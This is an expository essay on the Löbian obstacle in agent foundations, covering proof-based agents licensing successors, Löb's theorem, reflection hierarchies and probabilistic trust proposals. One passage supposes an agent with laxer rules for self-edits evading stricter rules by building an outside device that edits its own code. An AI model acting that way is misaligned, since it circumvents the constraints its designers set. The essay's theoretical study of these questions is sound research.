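# Descending chains of weaker theories and iterated reflection as grounds for trusting a successor

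## Why a parent agent needs a proof that its successor reasons soundly

A self-improving agent is a program that can rewrite its own code or build another program to succeed it. A mistake in either step may be impossible to undo, because the program that made it is gone. One cautious policy is to let the agent take such a step only when it has a mathematical proof that the result will serve its goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied such agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) and found that an agent that requires proof cannot straightforwardly approve even a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

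The problem comes from theorems by Kurt Gödel (1931) and Martin Löb (1955). Roughly, no consistent system of axioms for arithmetic can prove that its own proofs are trustworthy, but a stronger system can prove this about a weaker one. So an agent can approve a successor with weaker axioms, which can approve a successor with still weaker axioms, and this descending chain of theories seems bound to run out. Logicians had long before studied chains of increasingly strong theories. Alan Turing in the 1930s and Solomon Feferman in 1962 started from a theory they accepted, added the statement that it is trustworthy, did the same to the enlarged theory, and asked how far this process of iterated reflection could go.

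### An agent that acts only on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent has a goal G, a list of possible actions, and a *theory*, meaning a computably listed set of axioms and everything that follows from them. It performs an action only after proving in its theory that the action either achieves G or leaves the world in some harmless default condition D. If it finds no such proof, it does nothing, which leads to D.

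In one example, the goal is for two registers, memory cells that hold one number each, to contain numbers that sum to 8 and multiply to 12. An agent that considers writing 2 and 6 can prove that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, so it writes them. The numbers 3 and 5 also sum to 8, but their product is 15, so the agent finds no proof that they meet the goal and leaves the registers unchanged.

Now suppose the agent builds a second agent to write to the registers. Building is an action too, so by the same rule the parent must prove that building the successor leads to G or D. The task is small enough that the parent could run the successor's program, see that it writes 2 and 6, and check the sums. But then the successor would be useless, because the parent would have already done its thinking. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014)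 argues more generally that a parent able to check what its successor would do in every scenario would already know the successor's actions, and the successor would be no smarter than the parent.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* uses the standard illustration, chess. Someone who writes a program that plays far better than they do becomes more sure that it will win and less sure of its next move. The principle requires a parent agent to approve a successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will see, compute or do. In the formal model, the parent may prove things about all of the successor's actions at once, but it is not allowed to work out in advance which one the successor will take.

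This requirement makes the problem hard, and the usual mathematics of rational choice does not respect it. MIRI's *New report* (2015) notes in its abstract that expected utility maximisation fails to reflect the Vingean principle. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, where Soares and Fallenstein worked.) Proof-based agents at least give a clean model of reasoning about a mind whose actions one cannot predict.

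Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered a clean model as a clearly defined problem to study, not as a design for a real AI. MIRI's abstract grants that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. There is still a decent case for starting with this model. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, concede that logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical environment, but a successor's source code is a mathematical object, and logic suits it well. People who need very high confidence in a program, such as the makers of autopilots, already use formal methods. Some researchers now build small systems on the same pattern. For example, Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, describes an interpreter that accepts a change to its own rules only with a proof that a mechanical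 checker has passed.

### The step that needs more than the source code

A parent *licenses* a successor when it approves building it because it has proved that the successor's actions will serve the goal. Suppose the parent reasons in a theory T and the successor in a theory T′. Write do(b) for "the successor performs action b", and □′φ for "T′ proves φ". For simplicity, the successor takes at most one action. The parent has the successor's source code and reasons in T as follows.

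1. For every action b, if do(b), then □′(do(b) → G or D). The code lets no action through without such a proof.
2. If the successor does nothing, then D.
3. For every action b, if □′(do(b) → G or D), then it is true that do(b) → G or D.
4. So for every action b, if do(b), then G or D. This follows from lines 1 and 3.
5. Either the successor performs some action or it does nothing, so by lines 2 and 4 the outcome is G or D. The parent may build it.

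Lines 1 and 2 are facts about the program's text, which ordinary program verification can check. Lines 4 and 5 are elementary logic. **Line 3 needs the assumption that whatever the successor proves is true.** This assumption depends on T′ being sound, which the code doesn't establish because it guarantees only that a proof exists.

Even when the parent can solve the whole problem in advance, it still needs a fact about the successor's theory, which line 3 supplies. Suppose the registers hold numbers from 0 to 8. The parent can check all 81 pairs and find that two work (2 and 6, in either order) and 79 do not. But it still has to show that the successor will not write one of the 79. The successor writes 3 and 5, for example, only if T′ proves, among other things, that 3 × 5 = 12. The parent knows that T′ also proves 3 × 5 ≠ 12, as any theory with basic arithmetic does. Hence the successor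 writes 3 and 5 only if T′ proves a contradiction, and to rule that out the parent must prove that T′ is consistent.

Fallenstein and Soares found the same gap in a more complex design. Their agent has a *fallback policy*, a safe default such as doing nothing, and a *suggester*, a clever component that nobody fully trusts. The suggester proposes an action together with a proof that its expected utility is at least that of the fallback. The agent checks the proof and follows the fallback policy if the proof is missing or wrong. If the agent considers turning itself into a new agent of the same design, the switch is provably acceptable only if three conditions hold. The expected utility of switching must equal the expected utility of letting the new agent act on whatever it observes next. The new fallback must do at least as well as the old one. And the new agent must never do worse than its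 own fallback.

The parent can tell from the source code that the new agent either falls back or takes an action with a checked proof attached. To conclude that such an action is at least as good, the parent must also assume that the theorems of T′ are true, and this assumption is hard to justify. The human designers made the same assumption about the first agent's theory when they built it. They believed the theory, so they trusted the agent's proofs. Ideally, the agent could repeat this argument when it builds a successor, but whether it can depends on what a theory can prove about proofs.

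### Provability as a statement about numbers

The usual base theory here is *Peano arithmetic*, or PA. Its axioms state the basic facts about zero, adding one, addition and multiplication, along with the principle of induction. By induction, if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA has one induction axiom for each property its language can express, so it has infinitely many axioms, but a computer can check whether a given sentence is one of them.

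PA is about numbers, but Gödel showed how it can also express statements about proofs. A formula is a finite string of symbols and a proof is a finite list of formulas, so we can code both as numbers. A mechanical procedure can check whether the number x codes a proof of the formula with code y, and PA has a formula that expresses this relation. Putting "there is a number x such that" in front of it gives an arithmetical statement that the formula with code y has a proof. We write □φ for "T proves φ" in this sense. The sentence Con(T), which states that T is *consistent*, is then "not □(0 = 1)", which says that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1.

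Logicians classify arithmetical sentences by their unbounded quantifiers. *Back to Basics* (Smith 2009) gives the standard definitions. A quantifier is *bounded* if it ranges only up to some given number, as in "there is a divisor of n below n". A sentence is **Σ1** if it is equivalent to "there is a number such that…" followed by a formula with only bounded quantifiers, and **Π1** if it is equivalent to "for every number…" followed by such a formula. "This program halts at some step" is Σ1, while "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" and Con(T) are both Π1. An agent's goals can be classified in roughly the same way. "At some time the button goes down" is Σ1 and "at no time does the reactor overheat" is Π1, at least if the world is computable.

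PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, because some number witnesses the sentence and even a weak theory can check the witness. A true Π1 sentence has no such witness and may have no proof. But a consistent theory with enough arithmetic to check witnesses cannot prove a *false* Π1 sentence, because it would also prove the sentence's negation, which is a true Σ1 sentence.

So consistency guarantees the truth of only some of a theory's theorems. Soundness is a stronger condition: a theory is *sound* if it proves only sentences that are true of the ordinary natural numbers. The classic example of a consistent but unsound theory is PA + ¬Con(PA), which adds to PA the axiom that PA proves 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, then so is this theory, because PA does not prove Con(PA) (Gödel's second theorem, stated below). But the extra axiom is then false. It is a Σ1 sentence, so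 the theory lacks what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* calls 1-consistency, which amounts to proving no false Σ1 sentence.

Suppose a successor reasons in PA + ¬Con(PA) and its job is to make an alarm ring eventually. It considers a plan to search through all proofs in PA and ring the alarm when it finds one that ends in 0 = 1. Its theory proves that the plan works, so the successor follows its rule exactly, yet the alarm never rings. If its job had been to keep something from ever happening, consistency alone would have ruled out a false theorem about success. How much a parent needs to know about the successor's theory T′ therefore depends on the goal.

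A theory with a false axiom can be free of contradiction because its axioms may all hold in some structure other than the ordinary numbers. A *model* of a theory is any structure in which all its axioms hold. The *standard model* of PA consists of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but PA also has *nonstandard* models, which contain additional elements. To show that one exists, we add to PA a new name c, with the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these axioms, and a large enough ordinary number, taken as c, satisfies any finite set of them. The extended theory is therefore consistent, and by another theorem of Gödel's every consistent theory has a model. A model of this theory contains all the ordinary numbers and an element c greater than all of them.

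PA + ¬Con(PA) has only nonstandard models. Each contains an element that satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". No ordinary number satisfies it, so this element is larger than every ordinary number. The "proof" it codes has a nonstandard number of lines and is therefore not a real proof. The theory proves that some number satisfies the formula, even though it also refutes the formula for each ordinary number.

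### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory that has a computable list of axioms and contains enough arithmetic (PA has plenty) does not prove its own consistency.

The theorem limits what a theory can prove about itself. A theory can still have a convincing consistency proof in a stronger theory, and mathematicians have such proofs for many theories, including PA. A theory's proof of its own consistency would not reassure an outsider anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. But the parent agent needs the consistency of T′ as a premise in line 3, and T cannot prove that premise if T′ is the same theory as T. The same problem arises if T′ is stronger and includes T, because a proof in T that T′ is consistent would also show that T is consistent.

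Löb's theorem is sharper, and it is the one that gives the *Löbian obstacle* its name. For a theory T of the same kind and any sentence A:

*If T proves □A → A, then T proves A.*

One would expect a decent theory to prove "if I can prove A, then A" quite generally, whether or not it can prove A. By Löb's theorem it does so only for sentences A that it proves anyway. (The converse is trivial: a theory that proves A also proves that anything at all implies A.)

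Löb's proof resembles Curry's paradox. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Assume that S is true. Then both S and the condition in S hold, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if S is true, then Santa Claus exists, which is S itself. Hence S is true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable", which makes the argument a valid proof in arithmetic.

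It rests on three facts about provability, each of which holds for PA:

- **P1.** If T proves A, then T proves □A. Given an actual proof, T can verify that it is one.
- **P2.** T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Put a proof of A → B and a proof of A end to end, add one line, and the result is a proof of B.
- **P3.** T proves □A → □□A. This is P1 again, carried out inside T, and checking it for PA takes about a dozen tedious pages.

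The argument also needs the *diagonal lemma*, which lets a sentence refer to itself through its code number. For any property that T can express, there is a sentence S that T proves equivalent to "the sentence with S's code has the property". Smith shows in a few lines how to construct S by putting a formula's own code number into that formula. We apply the lemma here to the property "if this sentence is provable, then A".

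Suppose T proves □A → A. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* sets out the argument in twelve lines, and T proves each line.

1. S ↔ (□S → A). This is the self-referring sentence from the diagonal lemma: S holds exactly if the provability of S implies A.
2. S → (□S → A). One half of line 1.
3. □(S → (□S → A)). T has proved line 2, so by P1 it proves that line 2 is provable.
4. □S → □(□S → A). P2 moves the box inwards: if S is provable, then so is "□S → A".
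5. □S → (□□S → □A). P2 once more, on the right-hand side.
6. □S → □□S. This is P3.
7. □S → □A. Line 5 asks for both □S and □□S, and by line 6 the first brings the second with it.
8. □A → A. The assumption. The proof uses it only here.
9. □S → A. Chain lines 7 and 8.
10. S. By line 1, S is equivalent to line 9, which T has just proved.
11. □S. P1 applied to line 10.
12. A. Lines 9 and 11.

The proof is unremarkable up to line 7, where T has proved that if S is provable then A is provable. This holds for any A, including false ones. Line 8 replaces "A is provable" with "A", and four lines later A has a proof.

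Gödel's second theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let A be 0 = 1, and suppose T proves Con(T), the statement that 0 = 1 has no proof in T. Then T also proves "□(0 = 1) → 0 = 1", because a conditional is true when its "if" part is false. By Löb's theorem, T proves 0 = 1.

In the register example, let A be the statement 3 × 5 = 12. If the parent's theory contained line 3 of the licensing argument for a successor with the same theory, it would prove "if I can prove that 3 × 5 = 12, then 3 × 5 = 12". It would therefore prove that 3 × 5 = 12, and the parent could write 3 and 5 itself without building a successor. Fallenstein and Soares similarly conclude that if their agent's theory proved its own soundness, it would prove that every possible action is at least as good as the new fallback, which would make the fallback the worst of all policies.

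They also apply the point to the *Gödel machine*, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. Such a machine cannot verify a successor that uses the same proof system. It also has trouble proving that a rewrite is better than staying as it is. If it stays as it is, it keeps a verifier that it cannot prove consistent, and an inconsistent verifier might accept a bogus proof in favor of any rewrite, including one that installs the best possible policy. The machine cannot rule out that lucky accident, so it cannot prove that a proposed rewrite is strictly better.

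An example from the same paper suggests that an agent can benefit from being unable to trust its own future proofs. An agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice a moment later with the same source code. It reasons: "If I wait, then next time I will either press the button or have found a good argument that it will get pressed anyway. Either way it gets pressed, so I may wait." It reasons the same way at every later moment, so the button never gets pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*. An agent could formalize this reasoning if its theory let it trust its own future proofs. Ordinary set theory does not, so an agent that uses it presses the button. The obstacle that stops the parent from approving a harmless copy therefore also stops it from putting off its task indefinitely, and any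 remedy has to remove the first effect while keeping the second.

Replacing proofs with probabilities avoids Löb's theorem but does not by itself give the parent a reason to trust its successor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes up Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and sketches results in which agents that maximise expected utility do not want to modify themselves. But the paper acknowledges that in one of its theorems the agent trusts itself only because it is assumed to believe that its decisions are good. An earlier probabilistic system, which Paul Christiano and colleagues devised to get round the Löbian obstacle, ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as the proof-based systems had.

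### Reflection principles

What line 3 requires has a name in logic. A *reflection principle* for a theory T is a collection of axioms of the form "if T proves this, it is true". The simplest version has one axiom, □A → A, for each sentence A. The parent needs slightly more, because it makes a claim about all the successor's actions b without knowing which one will occur. The version that fits is *uniform reflection*, RFN(T), which contains for every formula φ(x) the axiom

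*for every number n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n).*

It matters that the axiom itself contains the quantifier "for every number". If T is consistent, it can prove for each particular number, by a finite check, that the number does not code a proof of 0 = 1, but it cannot prove the single sentence that no number does. An agent that must approve a successor before seeing its proofs needs that general sentence, so proofs of the individual cases are not enough.

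No consistent theory T of the kind discussed here proves its own uniform reflection. When φ(n) is the formula 0 = 1, which does not contain n, the reflection axiom becomes "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". This is equivalent to Con(T), which T does not prove, by Gödel's second theorem. By Löb's theorem, T proves the reflection axiom for a formula φ only when it already proves φ(n) for every n.

The diagonal lemma lets us define a theory whose axioms include uniform reflection for that same theory, but this theory is inconsistent. We can instead add RFN(T), the uniform reflection principle for T, to T. If T is sound, this gives a stronger sound theory, T+1, which proves that T's theorems are true. But the new axioms cover only proofs in T, so proofs that use the new axioms need a further reflection principle, which gives T+2, and so on.

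The obstacle does not affect proofs that the parent already has. If a successor shows it a finished proof in T, the parent can check the proof and assert the conclusion itself, since it can take the same steps. More generally, since PA is sound, whenever PA proves that A is provable in PA, PA also proves A. But no theory of this kind proves, for arbitrary A, that if A is provable, then A holds. A parent that could inspect each of its successor's proofs before the successor acted on it would not need this conditional. It would then be supervising the successor's every move, which the Vingean principle rules out as a model of delegation.

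### Why descent comes to an end

A parent that reasons in T+1 can approve a successor that reasons in T, and a parent in T+2 can approve one in T+1. Each generation loses a level, so a chain that starts at a finite level eventually ends. One natural idea is to start at an infinite level, which requires numbers that continue counting past the finite ones.

*Ordinals* are positions in a counting order that continues past all the finite numbers. First come 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The first position after all of these is ω. Then come ω+1, ω+2, ω+3 and so on, and the first position after all of those is ω·2. There is nothing mystical about such an order. List the even numbers first and then the odd ones: 0, 2, 4, 6, … 1, 3, 5, 7, …. In this list the number 0 has position 0, the number 2 has position 1, and the number 1, which comes after infinitely many others, has position ω. The number 3 has position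 ω+1. The list as a whole has length ω·2. (Ordinals go on far beyond this, and for a theory to refer to them it needs some notation for them, which turns out to be a subject in itself.)

A descending sequence of ordinals always ends, although an ascending one can go on forever. For example, a descent from ω·2 must first step to some ω+n or lower, because no ordinal is immediately below ω·2. If it lands on ω+1000, it can take at most a thousand steps to reach ω. No ordinal is immediately below ω either, so the next step lands on a particular finite number. If that number is a billion, at most a billion steps remain. The descent therefore ends, but nobody can say in advance how long it will take, because that depends on where those two steps land.

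Logicians call an order *well-founded* if it has no infinite descent. For ordinals, this is equivalent to every non-empty collection having a least member, since the members of an infinite descent would form a collection without one. The negative whole numbers are not well-founded, because −1, −2, −3 and so on descend forever. Nonstandard models of arithmetic are not well-founded either, when viewed from outside the model. Such a model has an element c greater than every ordinary number, and the sequence c, c − 1, c − 2 and so on never reaches an ordinary number. PA's induction axioms do not rule this out, because they apply only to collections that PA's language can define, and the collection of nonstandard elements is not one of them.

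If each agent's theory has an ordinal as its level, and an agent can license only successors at lower levels, then every line of successors is finite. An agent that starts at level ω can allow a million generations or a trillion, but it must choose a finite limit when it builds its first successor.

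## A finite stack of theories: each successor trusts one level less

In the stack T, T+1, T+2 and so on, T+(n+1) is T+n with the uniform reflection axioms for T+n, written RFN(T+n). If T is sound, every level is sound.

### Three delegations from PA+3

In this example, four agents share a goal G and a harmless default D. A3 acts on proofs in PA+3, A2 on proofs in PA+2, A1 on proofs in PA+1, and A0 on proofs in PA. At first only A3 exists.

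1. A3 considers building A2. From the source code it can see that A2 performs an action b only after proving in PA+2 that do(b) → G or D. The axioms RFN(PA+2) belong to PA+3, and one of them is: for every action b, if PA+2 proves "do(b) → G or D", then do(b) → G or D. This is line 3 of the licensing argument, so A3 finishes the proof and builds A2.
2. A2 considers building A1, whose proofs are in PA+1. The axiom it needs is the same sentence with PA+1 in place of PA+2. It belongs to RFN(PA+1), which A2 has, so A2 builds A1.
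3. A1 builds A0 by the same argument, using RFN(PA).

A3 does not need to look ahead to later steps. Building A1 is one of A2's possible actions, and A2 does it only if it has a proof in PA+2 that doing so leads to G or D. A3's axiom covers every action b, including this one, so A3 has in effect approved A1 without knowing that A2 would build it.

A0 can still do the register task, and PA is enough for most ordinary mathematics about whole numbers. But PA contains no reflection axioms for PA, so A0 cannot license a copy of itself, the same program with a faster proof search, or its own plan to switch off and finish the job tomorrow with the same code. It can still build a machine whose behavior it can work out completely, such as a timer that writes 2 and 6 at noon.

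The levels limit how many generations of successors there can be, but not how many agents each generation can contain. A3 can build a million agents at level PA+2 and replace each one that breaks. If A3 stays in place permanently and does all the building itself, it never runs out of levels, but it also never improves.

### Below PA and between the levels

A0, which reasons in PA, can still trust a successor whose axioms are a finite subset of PA's. Any single proof in PA uses only finitely many axioms, and for every finite set F of its own axioms, PA proves RFN(F). PA cannot define truth for all arithmetical sentences, but for each number k it can define truth for sentences with at most k alternating layers of "for every" and "there is". A proof from F can be rewritten so that no line exceeds a fixed complexity, and PA can then use the truth definition for that complexity to show by induction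 that each line is true.

So A0 can license a successor that has, for example, the first million axioms of PA. If those axioms include enough induction, that successor can license another with less induction, at least for goals that simple sentences can express. The sequence of successors ends when their theories have hardly any induction left.

A0 still cannot trust all of PA, even though every proof a PA-successor finds will use only finitely many axioms, and PA proves each finite set of its axioms consistent. PA proves these facts one set at a time, but it does not prove the single sentence that every finite set of its axioms is consistent, because that sentence is equivalent to Con(PA). A0 therefore has to choose a set before it knows which proofs its successor will need.

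An agent in PA+1 can also license a successor whose theory lies between PA+1 and PA. Let S be any one sentence that PA+1 proves, and let the successor's theory be PA + S, which is PA with S as an extra axiom. If PA + S proves φ(n), then PA proves S → φ(n). By RFN(PA), S → φ(n) is then true. Since PA+1 proves S, φ(n) holds.

This argument lets a single level support many delegations. Let C1 be Con(PA), C2 be Con(PA + C1), C3 be Con(PA + C2), and so on. PA+1 proves C1. By the argument just given, it also proves that PA + C1 is sound, which yields C2, and repeating the argument yields every sentence up to C1000. For a goal such as "at no time does the reactor overheat", a parent needs only its successor's consistency. An agent in PA+1 can then build a successor in PA + C1000, which can build one in PA + C999, and so on down to PA, for about a thousand delegations in all. The limit of three delegations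 from PA+3 therefore applies only when each successor drops a full level. An agent that takes smaller steps can have a longer chain of successors, but the chain still ends.

### Why an agent cannot license upwards

A mathematician who works in PA can switch to set theory and regard the change as an upgrade, but a proof-based agent cannot approve the same change. Suppose the agent's theory T proves uniform reflection for a theory T′ and also proves that T′ contains T. Then, for any sentence φ, T proves that if T proves φ, then T′ proves φ, and that if T′ proves φ, then φ. So T proves its own reflection principle, and by Löb's theorem it proves every sentence, including 0 = 1.

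*Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (Halbach 2026) gives an even shorter derivation of the contradiction. Let γ be a sentence that T proves equivalent to "T does not prove γ".

1. If T proves γ, then not γ. This follows from the choice of γ.
2. If T proves γ, then γ. This is T's reflection axiom for γ.
3. So T does not prove γ, since otherwise γ and its negation would both hold.
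4. So γ, by the choice of γ.
5. T has just proved γ, and so it also proves "T proves γ". This contradicts line 3.

The argument needs the diagonal lemma and fact P1 (a theory that proves A also proves that it proves A), but not P2 or P3. Halbach states it for any computably axiomatized theory that extends Robinson arithmetic, a very weak relative of PA with no induction. Moving the whole stack to a weaker base theory would therefore not make upward licensing possible.

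Two agents cannot vouch for each other either. Suppose T proves reflection for T′ and T′ proves reflection for T. Then for each sentence φ, T′ proves "if T proves φ, then φ", and T proves that T′ proves this conditional. By reflection for T′, T also proves the conditional itself. T therefore proves its own reflection axiom for every φ, which makes it inconsistent. The same reasoning rules out longer circles, in which the last agent vouches for the first.

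The first argument requires T to *prove* that T′ contains T. If T′ contains T but T cannot prove this, the first step is missing and the contradiction does not follow.

### Starting at an enormous level

A practical person might object that none of this matters if the first agent starts high enough, say at PA+10^100. The program that lists the axioms of PA+10^100 is hardly longer than the one for PA+3, since only the number changes. Anyone who believes that PA is sound has the same reason to believe that PA+10^100 is. An agent that replaced itself a billion times a second for the age of the universe, about 4 × 10^17 seconds, would use about 4 × 10^26 levels.

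One reply is that an agent can run out of levels sooner than one might think. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model, rewriting oneself is an action like any other. Even an agent that fixes a bug or swaps in a quicker lookup table produces a successor, which needs a license and must sit lower in the stack. An agent that improves itself through many small edits therefore uses up a level on each one, however trivial. This is a fair objection to PA+3 or PA+1000 but a weak one to PA+10^100, because no plausible number of edits would use up that many levels.

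The better reply is that the agent has reason to distrust itself. If an agent at PA+n reads its own source code, it learns that tomorrow it will act on whatever it has proved in PA+n by then, and it has no proof that this is safe. It would have to refuse an offer to build another machine with the same code, so by the same standard it should rewrite itself to use PA+(n−1), which it can prove sound. The rewritten agent then reads its own code and finds the same defect one level down. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff remark that such an agent would have cause to "panic" repeatedly. A larger n does not remove the defect and only allows more rewrites before the levels run out.

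One could program the agent to treat "carry on unchanged" as a default that needs no proof. The agent would then apply a different standard to itself than to an identical machine, which is awkward if it is meant to regard itself as part of the world. This is also not obviously safe, because an agent with different rules for internal changes and external actions may be able to evade the stricter rules, for example by building an outside device that edits its code.

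Whoever starts the agent at PA+10^100 has a reason to trust that theory, and the same reason applies equally well to PA+(10^100 + 1). The agent receives the conclusions of that reasoning up to an arbitrary level, but not the reasoning itself. This may be good enough for an engineer who wants a safe machine with a known lifetime, provided the machine behaves well when it notices the limit. But it doesn't explain how an agent could trust its own way of thinking, whatever the starting level n.

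### Agents with limited resources, and agents with beliefs

Few real agents act on proofs, so the obstacle may not apply to them. But having too little time and memory to search through all proofs is not enough to avoid it, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem for systems with bounded resources.

Speaking of belief instead of proof does not help either. Logicians model an agent's beliefs with a system called KD45, in which the agent believes every theorem of the system and whatever follows from its beliefs, believes that it holds those beliefs, and never believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, points out that these rules are enough to prove Löb's theorem once the agent can entertain sentences that refer to its own beliefs. Gödel's second theorem can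 then be derived from Löb's for beliefs too. Since the agent believes that it does not believe 0 = 1, it comes to believe 0 = 1.

The standard logic of knowledge, S5, does worse, because its agent ends up knowing every sentence. This follows from the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, which is a reflection principle. Ahrenbach proposes two logics with weaker axioms that avoid this result. An agent that reads its own source code will certainly encounter self-referential sentences, even if a defender of the old systems can reply that they were never meant for such sentences.

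### Agents that use probabilities

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's proof breaks if "the system proves A" is replaced with "the system gives A a probability of at least 1 − a", where a is some small number. The step that fails is P3, which goes from "A is provable" to "it is provable that A is provable". A system that had exact access to its own probabilities would run into contradictions over sentences like "the probability of this sentence is below 30%", so it can have access to them only to within a margin, which can be arbitrarily small but not zero. If A has a probability of at least 1 − a, the system can therefore establish only that this probability is at least 1 − a − b, for some small positive b. The self-referring sentence in Löb's proof has to meet the same threshold at the beginning and end of the argument, and the lost margin b prevents this.

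That shows only that the usual proof fails. Armstrong also gave a counterexample to the theorem itself. The system can prove that 0 = 1 is false, so it proves that "0 ≠ 1" has a probability above 0.9. If it can also prove that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it proves that "0 = 1" has a probability below 0.1. It therefore proves "if 0 = 1 has a probability of at least one half, then 0 = 1", because it has proved the "if" part false. If a probabilistic Löb's theorem held, the system would then prove 0 = 1, which it does not.

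Demski and colleagues note that Armstrong did not turn this into a positive result about trust, and they try to provide one. In their sense, an agent *trusts* another, which may be its own later self, if it would not prefer to modify it when given the chance. This differs from licensing, which requires that the successor provably serve the goal. An agent can trust itself and still have terrible goals, which it will then keep.

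Their agents follow *updateless decision theory*, or UDT, which tells an agent to respond to each situation in the way it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. In UDT 1.1, the agent compares whole policies, which are tables that assign an action to every possible observation, and picks the one with the highest expected utility. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They assume only that a policy's utility depends on the agent's outward behavior and not on, say, the language its code is written in. For any policy that includes self-modifications, another produces the same behavior without them, so the modifications add no utility. The proof is sound but has little to do with delegation, because the agent has settled every later choice in a single computation and has no later reasoning left to trust.

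UDT 1.0 is more realistic, since the agent works out only its response to the present observation. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red too. An agent with this weakness may well want to rewrite itself. The second theorem in the paper assumes that no such coordination problems exist.

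The third theorem is the interesting one. Suppose that an agent could alter its circuits this morning so as to force a certain response tonight. Is that ever better than leaving tonight's choice open? Demski and colleagues argue in steps that it is not:

- **Limited Self-Modification.** The alteration fixes exactly one response to another observation, and the forced response is not itself a self-modification.
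- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** Forcing the response is worth exactly as much as only *pretending* to alter the circuits, given that tonight's response will be the same one anyway. This value is at most that of the best possible combination of an ordinary action now and a response tonight.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** Suppose the agent knows only that tonight's response will be whatever a calculation of the best combination yields. It expects to do at least as well as if it had been told the best combination outright.
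- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that tonight's own calculation will pick the same response as the calculation of the best combination.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it will in fact choose by that calculation. The supposition about tonight therefore adds nothing, and the agent can drop it.

Only the value of the best ordinary action now remains, so forcing the response gains nothing. The agent reached this conclusion from a description of its own decision rule, without predicting tonight's choice, which is roughly what the Vingean principle requires.

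The proof depends mostly on Faith in Joint Argmax, which plays the same role as line 3 in the licensing argument. It lets the agent go from "my later self will calculate that this is best" to "this will turn out at least as well as the best". Löb's theorem no longer forbids such a premise, but the agent has not derived it from anything. Demski and colleagues acknowledge this. They compare the premise to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. They also note that the proof nests expectations inside expectations, which requires a probability distribution that can reason about itself, and that the best-known framework for this is not computationally feasible.

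A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, replaces the premise with a weaker one. If the agent's faith in its later calculation is off by at most ε, self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. For an agent that learns by repeated trials, the average error tends to zero, given some further conditions on how its choices in different situations depend on each other. This is progress, but an agent whose average error tends to zero can still make one mistake that destroys it. Demski and colleagues expect that some limits on self-modification will have to stay, because an agent that never sees all the consequences of a permanent change cannot learn from experience how good that change is.

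### Soundness as a belief outside the logic

Morgan Rogers, in *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, thinks the whole problem comes from a misreading. A formal logic only manipulates symbols. To use it, an agent needs a *semantic map* from the symbols to things in its environment, and soundness is a claim about that map. A chess program whose rules omit castling may reason flawlessly from them and still get real games wrong. No logic can certify its own semantic map, so every reasoner, human or artificial, already relies on an unproven belief in its own soundness. Rogers proposes that the agent hold this belief outside its logic. If it expects the conclusions of its own proofs in a logic L to be true, it should expect the same of anyone else's proofs in L.

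In the discussion under the essay, one reader objected that this only moves the problem. An agent that uses L and believes L is sound is using a larger logic, L′. It can trust an agent that uses L, but it has no belief about the soundness of L′. Rogers answered that the second agent's beliefs do not matter as long as it supplies valid proofs in L. In Rogers's view, both agents can hold the extra belief while accepting only proofs in L, so no hierarchy of logics arises. The reader kept asking what the agent would do differently. If it draws conclusions from its belief in its own soundness, it becomes inconsistent, and if it draws none, it is the same agent as before. Rogers accepted Löb's theorem and the proofs in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper but disputed that they create a problem.

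The proposal lets an agent build a successor, but it doesn't let that successor build another. Suppose agent A wants to build B, which acts only on proofs in L. A's argument that B is safe uses the belief that L is sound, so it is an argument in L′, and A may build B if A can act on such arguments. If B then wants to build C, its argument that C is safe would also have to use the soundness of L, so it is not a proof in L and B may not act on it. If we let B act on arguments in L′, then A needs the soundness of L′ before it can build B. In the terms used here, L′ is L+1, and the proposal is a stack with one level above the base. That is enough for a person who wants a machine to prove theorems, which is close to the case Rogers has in mind, but not for a machine that builds machines.

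Rogers also suggests that an agent should hold its belief in soundness with less than certainty, test it against the world and revise it after failures. This is sensible, but some failures never show up in a test. For example, the successor whose alarm is set to go off at a proof of 0 = 1 in PA is wrong forever, but nothing it ever observes will show that it is wrong.

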